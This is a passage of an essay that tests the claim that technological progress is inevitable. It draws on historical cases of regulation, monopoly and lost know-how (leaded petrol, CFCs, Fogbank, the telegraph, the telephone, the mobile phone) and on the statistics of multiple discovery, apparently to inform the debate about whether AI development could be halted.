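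Defenders of the premise can also reply that it covers only important capabilities, and that these two were not important. Edgerton would partly agree, since he calls Concorde a dreadful waste of money and writes that civil space missions had no economic use until quite recently. But the governments that paid for them thought they were important. It would also be circular to call a capability unimportant because people gave it up.

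Governments removed leaded petrol and CFCs on purpose. Oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, which happens when fuel explodes in the cylinder at the wrong moment. The lead came out in the exhaust and poisoned people, especially children. American regulators began cutting it in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to clean their exhaust. The lead in American petrol fell from about 186,000 tonnes in 1976 to less than 500 in 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, although some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

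Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and propelled sprays. Two chemists warned in 1974 that they would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1987, when world production was around a million tonnes a year, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to restrict CFCs, and every country eventually joined. After governments tightened the treaty, rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

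People still drive cars and own refrigerators, so neither case is a reversal. But both count against the claim that regulation has never stopped a technology, because each product worked, made money and had a large market. Barnett and colleagues could say, as they do about nuclear power, that substitutes made the bans easy, but regulation helped to produce the substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, wound down most of its research on alternatives around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as a treaty approached. Drago argues that a technology's harms create a market for something better, but with CFCs governments had to help create that market. So whether a technology has a good substitute may depend on how serious people are about restricting it.

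Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989 and then closed. About a decade later, when the government wanted more of it to refurbish old warheads, it found that the plant had kept few records and that nearly everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers followed the instructions they had, but the material they made did not work properly. They eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient. Nobody had known it mattered, and modern purification was removing it. Solving the problem took years and about $69 million.

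This loss happened in peacetime, in a rich country, to a technology that the government considered vital. Written instructions were not enough, because nobody had ever written down part of the skill. Something similar happened on a larger scale after the Second World War. American factories built more than 300,000 piston-engined aircraft between 1940 and 1945, a feat that Field thinks the country will never repeat. Most of what they learned applied only to products they soon stopped making. Jets were better than those aircraft, so this was hardly a reversal, but it shows that practical knowledge fades when production stops.

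### How much people use

Edgerton gives a typical timeline of twentieth-century technology: flight in 1903, nuclear power in 1945, contraception in 1955 and the internet in 1965. He points out that every date marks an invention or a first use. Such a timeline cannot show technology going backwards, because it leaves out when people stopped using things. Edgerton proposes a second kind of history, covering when people used each technology, how much they used it, and what else they could have used. He told the publisher OUP in an interview that both kinds are necessary and that the mistake is to confuse them.

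Older technologies can remain in use long after newer ones appear, and some decline and later return. Steam power mattered more in 1900 than in 1800, both absolutely and relative to other sources of power. American farms' use of horses for power peaked around 1915, and in 1941 a farmer in Washington State was still using twenty mules to pull a combine harvester. In the first years of the twentieth century, petrol cars were briefly less common in the United States than steam or electric ones, and electric cars dominated in Chicago. Electric cars then declined almost everywhere, but Edgerton was already noting their comeback in 2008. Cable television declined in the 1950s and returned in the 1980s.

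Engineering feats can look like steady progress only because people forget earlier ones. In 2004 NASA's unmanned X-43A flew for ten seconds at about seven times the speed of sound, and a newspaper described the flight as the result of "a century's steady advance" since the Wright brothers. But pilots had already reached 6.7 times the speed of sound in the X-15 rocket plane, which flew from 1959 to 1968. The bomber that carried the X-43A into the air had also carried X-15s.

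A technology's use often falls when a better one arrives, so falling use alone is weak evidence against the view that technological progress is inevitable. Edgerton's remarks about choice are a stronger objection. No society can adopt every available technology, so choosing one means rejecting others, and most inventions are never used at all. People who infer from the telegraph, the car and the internet that technology always prevails are considering only technologies that succeeded.

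But nearly every technology has alternatives, as Edgerton himself stresses, and this supports both sides of the argument. Few technologies lack a good substitute, which is what Barnett and colleagues think makes a technology unstoppable. It also means that countries gave up very little in most of the refusals Edgerton describes. For example, a country that picks petrol cars over electric ones has not shown that it could do without cars.

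Barnett and colleagues' main example of a technology without a substitute is nuclear weapons, but Edgerton disputes that they lacked one, at least in 1945. American investigators estimated after the war that the Hiroshima bomb did as much damage as 220 bombers carrying ordinary bombs. The whole programme cost just under $2 billion and produced four bombs during the war, or about $500 million for each city's worth of destruction. In Edgerton's view, the spending made military sense only later, with the far more powerful hydrogen bomb and long-range rockets. Governments may have foreseen some of this, but the United States built the atomic bomb before anyone could have measured the advantage that is now supposed to explain why nobody could have stopped it.

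### A rising total with missing parts

Suppose a society has 1,000 capabilities in use, and every year it gains 50 and drops 30. The total rises by 20 each year, yet after ten years the society has dropped 300 capabilities. The total keeps rising as long as gains outnumber losses, whether the losses come from cost, law or forgetfulness. A technology that a government stopped before anyone used it would not count as a gain or a loss.

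Even a major technology's contribution can be hard to see in a country's total output. The economic historian Robert Fogel, whose work Edgerton describes, compared American railways with the canals and wagons that would have carried the freight without them. He estimated that railways added less than 5 percent to the country's output in 1890. The economy was growing so fast that without them it would have reached the same output in 1891 or 1892. A ban on railways would therefore have reduced measured productivity only slightly. Similarly, American output kept growing through the decades when the country built hardly any new nuclear plants.

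So the first premise can be true of the total even if governments stop one technology after another. Barnett and colleagues would answer that AI matters far more than the railway did, so stopping it would mean giving up very large benefits. People have given up large benefits before. Whether they could do so with AI depends on what their rivals would gain by going ahead, which we can't infer from a rising total.

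## How law and monopoly delayed the telegraph, the telephone and the mobile phone

Governments and monopolies delayed the telegraph, the telephone and later the mobile phone, even though the argument that technological progress is inevitable starts from the first two. It is harder to say how long these delays lasted, because in several cases a necessary component, such as a lasting battery or a cheap microprocessor, was also missing.

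### The telegraph

In 1816 Francis Ronalds built a working electric telegraph in his family's garden in Hammersmith, London. *The bicentennial of Francis Ronalds's electric telegraph* (2016), by his great-great-great-niece, the engineer Beverley Ronalds, describes how it worked. At each end of a buried wire, a clock turned a dial of letters and numbers behind a plate with a slit that showed one section at a time. The two dials turned in step. The wire normally carried a static charge, which pushed apart the two arms of a detector at each end. To send a letter, the operator waited until it appeared in the slit and then earthed the wire. The arms at the far end dropped, and the recipient read the same letter off the dial there.

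Ronalds offered the invention to the Admiralty, which already sent messages by semaphore through a chain of signalling stations within sight of each other. On 5 August 1816 the Admiralty replied that a telegraph was "wholly unnecessary". According to the American Physical Society (APS), the Admiralty had installed a new semaphore line between London and Portsmouth the week before. Ronalds saw no other customer and gave up. William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone took out the first English patent on an electric telegraph in 1837, 21 years after the Admiralty's refusal.

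The Admiralty doesn't deserve the blame for the whole 21-year delay. Ronalds's system worked only if two distant clocks stayed exactly synchronized. The telegraphs of the late 1830s used discoveries made after 1816: the link between electricity and magnetism (1820), Ohm's law for designing circuits (1827) and a battery that did not quickly run down (1836). Ronalds argued in 1860 that, after a fair trial, the government could have had a usable instrument at once and a better one soon after 1820. He may have been right that practice would have taught engineers a lot. He had already predicted that burying a wire would slow its signals, which other engineers established only about forty years later. But the Admiralty only declined to buy the telegraph. No law stopped Ronalds from looking for private investors, and the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) notes that he never patented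 the design.

France used the law to confine the telegraph to government use. In the 1830s two brothers in Bordeaux bribed operators of the state's optical telegraph to slip news of the Paris stock market into official messages, and other businessmen tried to set up private lines. In 1837 parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, to send signals from place to place without permission "by telegraphic machines or by any other means". This wording also covered the electric telegraph, which had barely been invented. The state opened its own electric line from Paris to Rouen in 1845 but did not let the public send messages until March 1851, about six years after British and American customers began sending telegrams.

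Chinese officials kept the telegraph out for longer. In 1865 a British merchant put up a short line near Shanghai without permission, and local people pulled down the poles with official encouragement. Officials feared that foreigners would use telegraph lines to extend their influence inland, and villagers objected to poles near family graves. A Danish company landed a cable at Shanghai in 1871, but the imperial government still refused to let foreigners build lines overland. The government changed its mind after a dispute with Russia over territory in Central Asia, when slow couriers put its diplomats and generals at a disadvantage. The statesman Li Hongzhang won approval in 1880 for a line from Tianjin to Shanghai, which opened in December 1881. The resistance had lasted about 16 years, and military rivalry helped to end it, as people who think technological progress is inevitable would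 predict.

### The telephone in Britain

The British Post Office bought the inland telegraph companies at great expense in 1870, and the telephone threatened that investment when it reached Britain in 1877. The Telegraph Act of 1869 had given the Postmaster General a monopoly over telegrams. According to the case summary *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London*, the Act's definition of a telegraph covered any equipment that sent messages "by means of electric signals". The Edison company argued that Parliament could not have meant to include a device not yet invented. In *Legal Testimony, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin), January 20th, 1880*, the physicist Thomson swore that he had not been thinking of telephones when he wrote a very general definition of "telegraph" for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

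On 20 December 1880 the court ruled that a telephone was a telegraph. The Spectator's *The Exchequer Division of the Supreme Court decided on Monday* reported a fear that inventors would lose their reward. It also reported the judge's view that the act was broad enough to cover electric signalling without a wire, which nobody could yet do. Like the French law of 1837, the act applied to a technology its drafters had not foreseen.

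BT Archives' *Private and municipal telephone companies* (2008) describes the compromise that followed. The companies owned the patents and the Post Office owned the right to carry messages, so the Post Office licensed the companies for 31 years from January 1881. Until August 1884, each licence covered only the area within four or five miles of a town centre. From 1896 the Post Office took over the trunk lines between towns, and in 1912 it became the monopoly supplier almost everywhere. An act of 1899 allowed local councils to run telephone systems, but only six of the 1,334 councils did, and only Hull's system lasted.

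The ruling may have slowed the telephone's adoption in Britain, but it did not delay its arrival, since an exchange had opened in London in August 1879. At the start of 1914 Britain had about 1.7 telephones for every 100 people and the United States had about 9.7. The United States had passed 1.7 around 1900, so Britain was about 14 years behind.

That gap is not a direct measure of the law's effect, because Americans were richer and British townspeople had a cheap and frequent post. Private business also contributed to the slow start. When a rival to the main London company offered telephones at £10 a year, half the usual price, the main company fought it in court and bought it in 1884. Germany's government monopoly had about 2.1 telephones per 100 people in 1914, not far above Britain's figure. Sweden, where private companies had competed vigorously with the state, had about 4.1, more than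 twice Britain's figure but less than half of America's. The comparison suggests that monopoly slowed the spread of the telephone but that it does not explain most of the American lead.

The United States had its own legal monopoly until Alexander Graham Bell's main patents ran out in 1893 and 1894. The country had about 266,000 telephones in 1893 and almost 1.4 million in 1900. Bunk's *The Progress Paradox* describes how new operators entered the market and drove prices down, but argues that technology stagnated in those years because no small company would pay for long-distance lines that its rivals could use. On this view, AT&T, the parent company of the Bell System, could afford to build the first coast-to-coast line in 1914 and found Bell Labs in 1925 because it had regained its monopoly. This is partly true of long-distance calls. But small independent companies began installing automatic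 exchanges in 1892, and the Bell companies did not do so on a large scale until after the First World War.

### What AT&T kept off its network

AT&T was just as slow with some of its own inventions. By 1934 Clarence Hickman of Bell Labs had built an answering machine that recorded callers on magnetic tape. The historian Mark Clark found in the company's records that managers shelved it because they feared customers would stop trusting the telephone with private conversations. AT&T also opposed other firms' recorders on its lines. In 1947 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephones and radio, decided to allow recording if a regular beep warned the other person. By then AT&T had kept recording off most American telephone lines for roughly 13 years, but it had not stopped magnetic recording elsewhere. The German firm AEG showed a tape recorder to the public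 in 1935, and American companies developed their own after the war from captured German machines.

AT&T's conditions of service, which it filed with the FCC, barred customers from attaching any device that it had not supplied. It applied the rule even to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped over the mouthpiece so that others in the room could not hear. The maker complained in 1948. The FCC sided with AT&T in 1955, but a federal appeals court overturned the decision the next year.

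The Carterfone let someone with a two-way radio, such as a worker on a remote ranch, talk to a telephone caller. The user placed an ordinary telephone handset in a cradle, and sound passed between the two devices without an electrical connection. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold about 3,500 of them from 1959, while AT&T threatened to cut off customers who used them. In 1968 the FCC ruled that AT&T's ban was unlawful. AT&T then made customers rent a protective device if they wanted to connect most equipment made by other suppliers. The FCC ended this requirement only in the late 1970s, by certifying safe equipment itself. After that, anyone could plug in an answering machine or a modem, which sends computer data over a telephone line.

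AT&T defended its rule by arguing that faulty attachments could harm the network. That was a reasonable worry about devices with an electrical connection, and certification eventually dealt with it, but it was a poor argument against a plastic cup that had no such connection.

In the 1980s it was regulators who kept voice mail off the telephone network. In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997), the economist Jerry Hausman describes how AT&T asked the FCC in 1981 for permission to offer voice mail as part of its ordinary service. The FCC refused, fearing that AT&T would use income from telephone bills to undercut rivals. The court settlement that broke up AT&T then barred its former local companies from offering voice mail until 1988. They introduced it in 1990, and Hausman puts the delay at five to seven years. He estimates that by 1994 voice mail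 was worth $1.27 billion a year to customers beyond what they paid for it, although answering machines did much the same job. A more cautious version of his calculation gives $480 million.

### The mobile phone

The first American mobile telephones used one powerful transmitter for a whole city, so each channel could carry only one call at a time across the area. Engel recalls in *The Early History of Cellular Telephone* that in one of the frequency bands the Bell companies used in the late 1960s, only three calls were possible in Manhattan at once. In 1976 the Bell System had 545 mobile customers in New York City and 3,700 on a waiting list.

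In December 1947 D. H. Ring of Bell Labs proposed a cellular network for mobile telephones in an internal memo. Such a network divides a city into small areas, or cells, each with its own weak transmitter. Cells far enough apart can use the same channel for different calls, and a central switch transfers the call when a caller drives from one cell to the next. To serve more people, the company splits the cells into smaller ones. But the network needed many channels from the start, and only the FCC could allocate them.

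AT&T asked for a block of frequencies in 1947, and the FCC replied that none was available. According to *A Brief History of Mobile Communications*, the FCC chose in 1949 to keep a wide band for new television channels, and it declined to act on a second request from AT&T in 1958. Broadcasters never filled those channels. Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier* counts 603 television stations on the air in 1962, ten years after the FCC had planned for 2,002.

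In 1968 the FCC asked whether to give some television channels to mobile radio, and in 1970 it proposed a large allocation. AT&T submitted a detailed design in December 1971. Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* describes the next twelve years of orders and appeals. In 1974 the FCC decided to license one network per city and reserve it for ordinary telephone companies, but in 1975 it opened the licence to any qualified carrier. Small mobile-radio companies sued because they still expected AT&T to win every licence, and lost in 1976. AT&T applied in 1975 to run a trial in Chicago, got permission in 1977 and began operating in January 1979. In 1982 the FCC settled on two competing networks per area and began accepting applications. The first commercial service opened in Chicago on 13 October 1983.

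Almost every organised interest had a reason to object to cellular service. Broadcasters wanted to keep their empty channels. The small mobile companies feared AT&T. Motorola made cellular equipment but sold far more radios to taxi firms and other fleets, which wanted the frequencies for themselves. AT&T did not push as hard as it could have, because it expected little demand for mobile calls. Around the time of its breakup in the early 1980s, it predicted about one million American subscribers by 1999, but there were 42 million by the end of 1996. Future customers did not know that a service was being delayed, so nobody lobbied for them.

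The delay did lead to some competition, since the FCC's plans of 1974 and 1975 would have created a monopoly in each city. But splitting the frequencies between networks raised costs. AT&T estimated that cutting each network's share from 64 to 20 megahertz increased the cost per user from about $650 to $1,600, not counting the telephone.

### How early it could have come

Regulators caused only part of the four-decade delay that Reason blames on them. Ring wrote in 1947 that the final objective "cannot be realized for a long time", as Morven's *More information on "Ring's Ma Bell* records. The switching equipment of the 1940s could not follow a moving car from cell to cell. Ericsson's *Breakthrough for mobile telephony* also explains that the idea depended on later electronics.

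Some of the parts needed for a cellular telephone were still missing around 1968. Engel, who helped to design AT&T's system, explains that a mobile radio then needed a separate crystal in a small heated oven for each channel, and a cellular telephone had to switch between about 800 channels. Engineers were only beginning to develop the microprocessors and frequency synthesisers that would make such switching possible, and some people at Bell Labs doubted that the system would work. Engineers planning a Scandinavian network concluded in 1970 that suitable microelectronics would not be available until 1980.

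Reason cites a more optimistic 1991 study by the consultancy National Economic Research Associates, which concluded that cellular networks could have been running in 1973 if the FCC had started licensing right after its 1970 decision. Engel calls the whole period after 1971 a delay that "only occurred in the US". But Japan's first network did not open in Tokyo until 1979, eight years after AT&T published its design, and the Scandinavian countries followed in 1981, so some of the American wait would have happened anyway.

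Tokyo's mobile network opened four years before Chicago's, and that gap is a cautious estimate of the delay that American regulation caused. The delay could have been longer, because AT&T was at least as advanced as its Japanese counterparts and might have opened a network before them if it had been free to build. The Chicago trial started less than two years after the FCC agreed to it. If the FCC had settled its rules in 1975, commercial service might have begun in 1977 or 1978, though with expensive equipment. Regulation could have caused a ten-year delay only if the electronics of 1973 were good enough for a commercial network, and the engineers' own accounts make that doubtful.

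### Hausman's estimate of the cost

Hausman measured how much Americans lost by not being able to buy a mobile phone. His measure was consumer surplus, the difference between the most that people would pay for something and what they actually pay. For a new product, this requires estimating the price at which nobody would buy it.

Using data from the 30 largest American metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993, Hausman found that a 1 percent rise in price reduced the number of subscribers by about 0.51 percent. This ratio is the price elasticity, ε. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises from its actual level p, it reaches zero when the price has gone up by p/ε. With q subscribers, the surplus is the triangle under that line:

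surplus = ½ × (p/ε) × q = pq/(2ε)

Americans were spending about $24 billion a year on mobile service. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.51 in magnitude, the consumer surplus was 24/(2 × 0.51), or about $24 billion a year. Hausman treats this as a lower bound because he expects the real demand curve to bend outwards, with a few people willing to pay very high prices. Using a curved demand function, he estimated $49.8 billion, with a standard error of $22.6 billion.

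He then imagined that by 1983 Americans had had mobile phones for ten years. If the price had been 50 percent higher than in 1994, the loss in 1983 alone would have been $33.5 billion in 1994 dollars. If demand had also been half as great, the loss would have been $16.7 billion. He suggests a total loss of nearly $100 billion for the whole delay. Jeffrey Rohlfs and colleagues had earlier estimated the total at more than $86 billion, in a study that Kwerel and Williams cite in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum*.

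Ariel Pakes, one of two economists who commented on Hausman's paper when it came out, objected that the method depends on guessing how people would behave at prices nobody has charged. In the curved version the surplus is infinite at this elasticity, so Hausman had to cut the calculation off at the market's position in 1985. Pakes still found the lower bound believable, since it is easy to imagine a business traveller for whom a mobile phone was worth more than $100 a month.

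Gregory Rosston, then deputy chief economist of the FCC, argued that Hausman had assumed far too low a price for the 1970s, only 50 percent above that of 1994. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. Rosston added that an earlier decision would probably have created monopolies, which might have charged more. Both men had an interest in the matter, since Rosston worked for the FCC and Hausman had given evidence for local telephone companies in a dispute with it.

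Another problem with the paper is that Hausman later raises his lower bound to $31 billion, which seems unnecessary. He does so because he considers a cut-off price of $97 a month implausibly low. But in his own calculation, $97 is the difference between the cut-off and the actual price of about $49, so the cut-off was about $146.

The total loss depends most on whether an earlier start would have moved the whole growth of the market forward. If so, Americans kept losing for years after service began in 1983, because each year they had fewer phones than they would have had. If most people were waiting for cheap handsets, the late start cost them much less, since handsets became cheap when chips did. Growth was slow at first, with only about 340,000 subscribers at the end of 1985. A loss of tens of billions of dollars is plausible, but $100 billion requires both a ten-year delay and a large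 market for expensive early phones.

Even the lower figures are evidence against the idea that a very valuable technology always reaches the market quickly. The FCC delayed a product worth billions of dollars a year, in a rich country whose own engineers had designed it. Barnett and colleagues could reply that hardly anyone knew how valuable it was, and the forecasts support that. Foreign competition also seems to have helped end the delay. Hausman thinks it might have been longer if other countries had not started first.

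### When policy sped things up

Governments also helped these technologies advance. Samuel Morse showed his telegraph to members of Congress in 1838, and in March 1843 Congress gave him $30,000 to build a line between Washington and Baltimore. The bill passed the House by only six votes. The line opened in May 1844 and proved that the system worked over a useful distance. Congress then declined to buy the patent, and private companies had built about 12,000 miles of line by 1850. Railways had already paid for telegraph lines in Britain, so an American company might have done the same a few years later. The grant probably advanced the American telegraph by years rather than decades. Ronalds had asked for much less, since the Admiralty could have tested his telegraph without committing to a whole line.

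In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case with the American government by signing a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement. As Jamison (2026) explains in *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation*, AT&T had to stay within its regulated communications business and license its patents widely. The decree made nearly 8,000 existing patents free to use, including patents on the transistor. Jamison argues that nobody can know how the decree affected AI, because "History does not provide control groups." Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) counts it among the decisions that made room for the internet.

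For patents, though, economists have built something close to a control group. Martin Watzinger and colleagues compared Bell's patents with other companies' patents of the same age and in the same technical fields. If free licences encouraged invention, later inventors should have cited Bell's patents more often after 1956, relative to the others. Citations by other companies rose by about 17 percent, and young and small companies accounted for much of the increase. Citations are an imperfect measure of invention, but the comparison removes trends that affected a whole field. The effect appeared only outside telecommunications. AT&T still controlled the telephone network and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so a rival with free patents had few potential customers.

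The decree also barred AT&T from selling mobile radios, which reduced what the company stood to gain from cellular service and left Motorola with a large business to protect. The decree probably sped up the spread of transistor technology but weakened AT&T, the main advocate of the mobile phone.

### The delays compared

Even without a ban, technologies used to spread slowly between countries. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated that countries began using a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. They inferred the starting dates from the shape of each country's adoption curve. For the telegraph and the telephone, estimates of this kind come to roughly half a century. Poverty, war and a lack of trained engineers account for much of the lag, and in some places so does law. China's 16 years of resistance to the telegraph were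 not unusual by this standard, although a government that wanted it could have had it much sooner.

The table lists the delays that the evidence supports, with the start and end dates used to measure them.

| Technology | Obstacle | Delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric telegraph, Britain | The Admiralty declined to test it | Up to 21 years (1816–1837), mostly because of missing science | New inventions and railway customers |
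| Public telegrams, France | A state monopoly | About 6 years (1845–1851) | The state admitted private messages |
| Telegraph lines, China | Officials refused permission | About 16 years (1865–1881) | A dispute with Russia |
| Telephone, Britain | Post Office licences and takeover | None in arrival; about 14 years behind America by 1914, only partly because of law | No clear end before 1914 |
| Recording calls, United States | AT&T's refusal | About 13 years (1934–1947) | An FCC ruling |
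| Carterfone | AT&T's ban on attachments | About 9 years (1959–1968) | An FCC ruling |
| Mobile phone, United States | FCC decisions and lawsuits | At least 4 years (1979–1983), perhaps 6 or more | New FCC rules, with service already running abroad |
| Voice mail, United States | The FCC and a court settlement | 5 to 7 years | Both restrictions lapsed or changed |

Law or private monopoly plausibly delayed several of these technologies by four to sixteen years, but law did not prevent any of them. The claims of much longer delays are wrong, because neither Ronalds nor Ring could have built a practical public network with the components available at the time.

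These delays were mostly by-products of other aims. The FCC wanted to reserve spectrum for television and later to have operators compete, the Post Office wanted to protect its telegraphs, and the French government wanted the telegraph for itself. Hardly any of the people responsible were trying to block the technology altogether, yet the delays lasted for years. The episodes therefore support the claim that regulation only delayed these particular technologies, but contradict the claim that it could not slow them by much.

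## Simultaneous invention as evidence of inevitability

Francis Ronalds gave up on the telegraph in 1816, and other people invented it without him. People who believe technological progress is inevitable cite cases like this. They argue that when several people independently make the same invention at about the same time, the world would still have had it even if one of them had refused to take part. Sociologists call such an invention a multiple discovery, or simply a multiple.

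### The telephone and the telegraph

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone. The same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an unfinished invention. The Patent Office recorded Bell's application as the fifth item that day and Gray's caveat as the thirty-ninth. Both men had been trying to send several telegrams along one wire at once by giving each telegram its own musical tone, because telegraph companies would pay well for a way to do it.

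Barnett and colleagues call the two designs "almost identical", which overstates the likeness. In Gray's transmitter, the voice moved a rod in a liquid, which changed the resistance of the circuit. Bell's drawing showed a membrane moving a piece of iron near an electromagnet, and his text mentioned a liquid only briefly, as an alternative. But when Bell first transmitted a sentence, on 10 March, he used a liquid transmitter much like Gray's. Ten years later the patent examiner swore that he had shown Bell Gray's caveat. This contradicted the examiner's earlier sworn statement, and Bell denied the claim.

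If the examiner was telling the truth in 1886, Bell did not arrive at that part independently. Neither man had transmitted speech when the lawyers filed. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, was unsure whether to class Gray's telephone as a serious attempt or only as a description of one. Gray thought it had little commercial value and went back to the telegraph. Somebody would probably have invented the telephone without Bell, but perhaps not in 1876.

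The telegraph is a clearer case of simultaneous invention. In 1837, Cooke and Wheatstone patented a system in which magnetic needles turned to point at letters. Samuel Morse had started work in 1832, apparently without knowing of earlier telegraphs, and in 1837 he demonstrated an instrument in New York that marked a code on a strip of paper. The machines were quite different, but they used the same recent discoveries about electricity and magnetism. Without Morse, the world would still have had a telegraph by about 1840, but it would not have used his code.

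### How common multiples are

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of multiples, discoveries and inventions made independently by more than one person, under the title "Are Inventions Inevitable?" The list had 148 entries, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*. The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264. In a 1961 passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which would make a discovery made only once the exception that needs explaining. Some discoveries look single only because a rival reads the published result and stops work. Others are repeated without anyone noticing at the time, as when later scientists repeated many of the findings Henry Cavendish had left unpublished.

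Such lists show that multiples happen, but not how often, because nobody compiled the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 63 percent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, and 1.2 percent said it had already happened on their current project. If those projects were halfway done on average, the risk of being beaten was about 2.5 percent per project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit each finished protein model in a database before publication, two teams had independently worked on the same protein in 2.9 percent of cases. Among American patents the figure was only about 0.02 percent, although inventors have good reason to abandon anything a rival has already patented.

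These rates imply that most discoveries would not soon be made by someone else. If the chance that another person makes a given discovery is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent. But important problems attract more people, which raises the annual chance. At 10 percent a year, the chance that nobody else makes the discovery within 20 years falls to 12 percent. Clancy concludes that central discoveries don't depend much on particular people, but that more minor ones do.

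Potter's figures support the part about the trunk. He took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for other people who had tried to make them. He found some parallel effort for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72, or 38 percent. The 105 include ideas that were only on paper, such as a 1926 patent for a transistor that nobody could have built with the materials of the time. It is also often hard to tell whether two inventors worked independently. Even so, 38 percent is far above anything in Clancy's review, and AI belongs with the major inventions.

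Kelly (2010) imagines rewinding history to see whether the same inventions would appear in much the same order. The closest real cases are periods when politics separated two groups of scientists. During the First World War, citations of work from the other side fell by 85 percent relative to their earlier share, and the two sides' research subjects grew less alike each year. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had failed to solve for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and found that the Soviets had done a great deal of work on such problems. Neither separation was complete, but scientists on the two sides did not simply make the same discoveries in parallel.

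### The Poisson model

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price pointed out that chance alone would produce many simultaneous inventions. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Some would grasp the same apple, and many apples would stay on the tree. The psychologist Dean Simonton later developed the idea.

Suppose that people make n attempts at a possible discovery and that each succeeds with a small probability p. The expected number of successes is λ = np. When n is large, the number of people who succeed follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k successes is

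P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

With λ = 1, the probability of no success is e^(−1), or 37 percent. The probability of exactly one is also 37 percent, which leaves 26 percent for two or more. Out of 1,000 possible discoveries, 264 would be multiples, which happens to be the number in Merton's list.

| People who make the discovery | Model, per 1,000 | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
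| 1 | 368 | Not collected |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

A historian in the model's world would see only the 632 discoveries that somebody made. Because 42 percent of these would be multiples, the historian might well conclude that discoveries are bound to happen, even though more than a third of the possible ones were never made. Potter's 38 percent would fit a λ of about 0.9, with 41 percent of possible inventions unmade.

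However, nobody has counted the discoveries that were never made. Simonton ran simulations with several assumptions about how scientists work, and these produced the same pattern of multiples but different numbers of missed discoveries. The model therefore shows that frequent multiples are compatible with many missed discoveries, but it doesn't establish that 37 percent is the true share missed.

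Merton also found far more discoveries with six or more discoverers than the model predicts, as the bottom row of the table shows. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same long tail in three other datasets. In one, they grouped 12,564 influential papers by the earlier work each had displaced in later citations. One would expect a long tail if some discoveries attract far more effort than others. Suppose that half of all possible discoveries have a λ of 1.9 and the other half 0.1. The average is still 1 and the share of multiples rises slightly, to 29 percent, but the share that nobody makes rises to 53 percent.

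Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. Their data cannot establish this, because the study started from breakthroughs that had happened. Their example of the DNA double helix is also doubtful. They say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the structure independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had used Franklin and Gosling's X-ray results.

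Determinists can better reply that λ is not fixed but grows as people keep trying. If it grows without limit, the chance that a discovery stays unmade shrinks towards zero. This reasoning underlies Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, and it makes a strong case that the discovery will eventually be made. But λ grows because of people's efforts, so cutting funding slows its growth.

### Inventions that waited

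Barnett and colleagues write that once the prerequisites exist, "invention follows quickly", which is a stronger claim than that it follows eventually. But several inventions seem to have appeared long after people could first have made them.

Penicillin went undeveloped for eleven years after Fleming noticed it in 1928, and Grace adds that people had seen for thousands of years that moulds and plants could stop bacteria from growing. The Oxford team that eventually purified it did so largely by moving it between a solvent and water, which was ordinary chemistry. A determinist can still argue that the skill to purify it had been missing, because Fleming's mould produced tiny amounts of an unstable substance and a team of London chemists tried in 1932 and gave up. But the Oxford team's advantages were persistence and a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, not new chemistry. Fleming's observation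 was also lucky, because a stray mould had contaminated one of his dishes. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, observes that when only one person makes an invention, the reason is often an accident of this kind.

The flying shuttle is harder to explain. A weaver on an ordinary loom passed the shuttle through the threads by hand, so wide cloth needed two people. In 1733 John Kay mounted the shuttle in a track and attached a cord that flung it from side to side. People had been weaving for five thousand years by then, as the legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Kay's device needed a horizontal loom with treadles, which reached Europe only around the eleventh century, but that still leaves some 600 years in which any good carpenter could have made the device. The shortage of yarn, which made faster weaving of little use, does not explain why Kay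 succeeded when he did, because yarn was still scarce in 1733.

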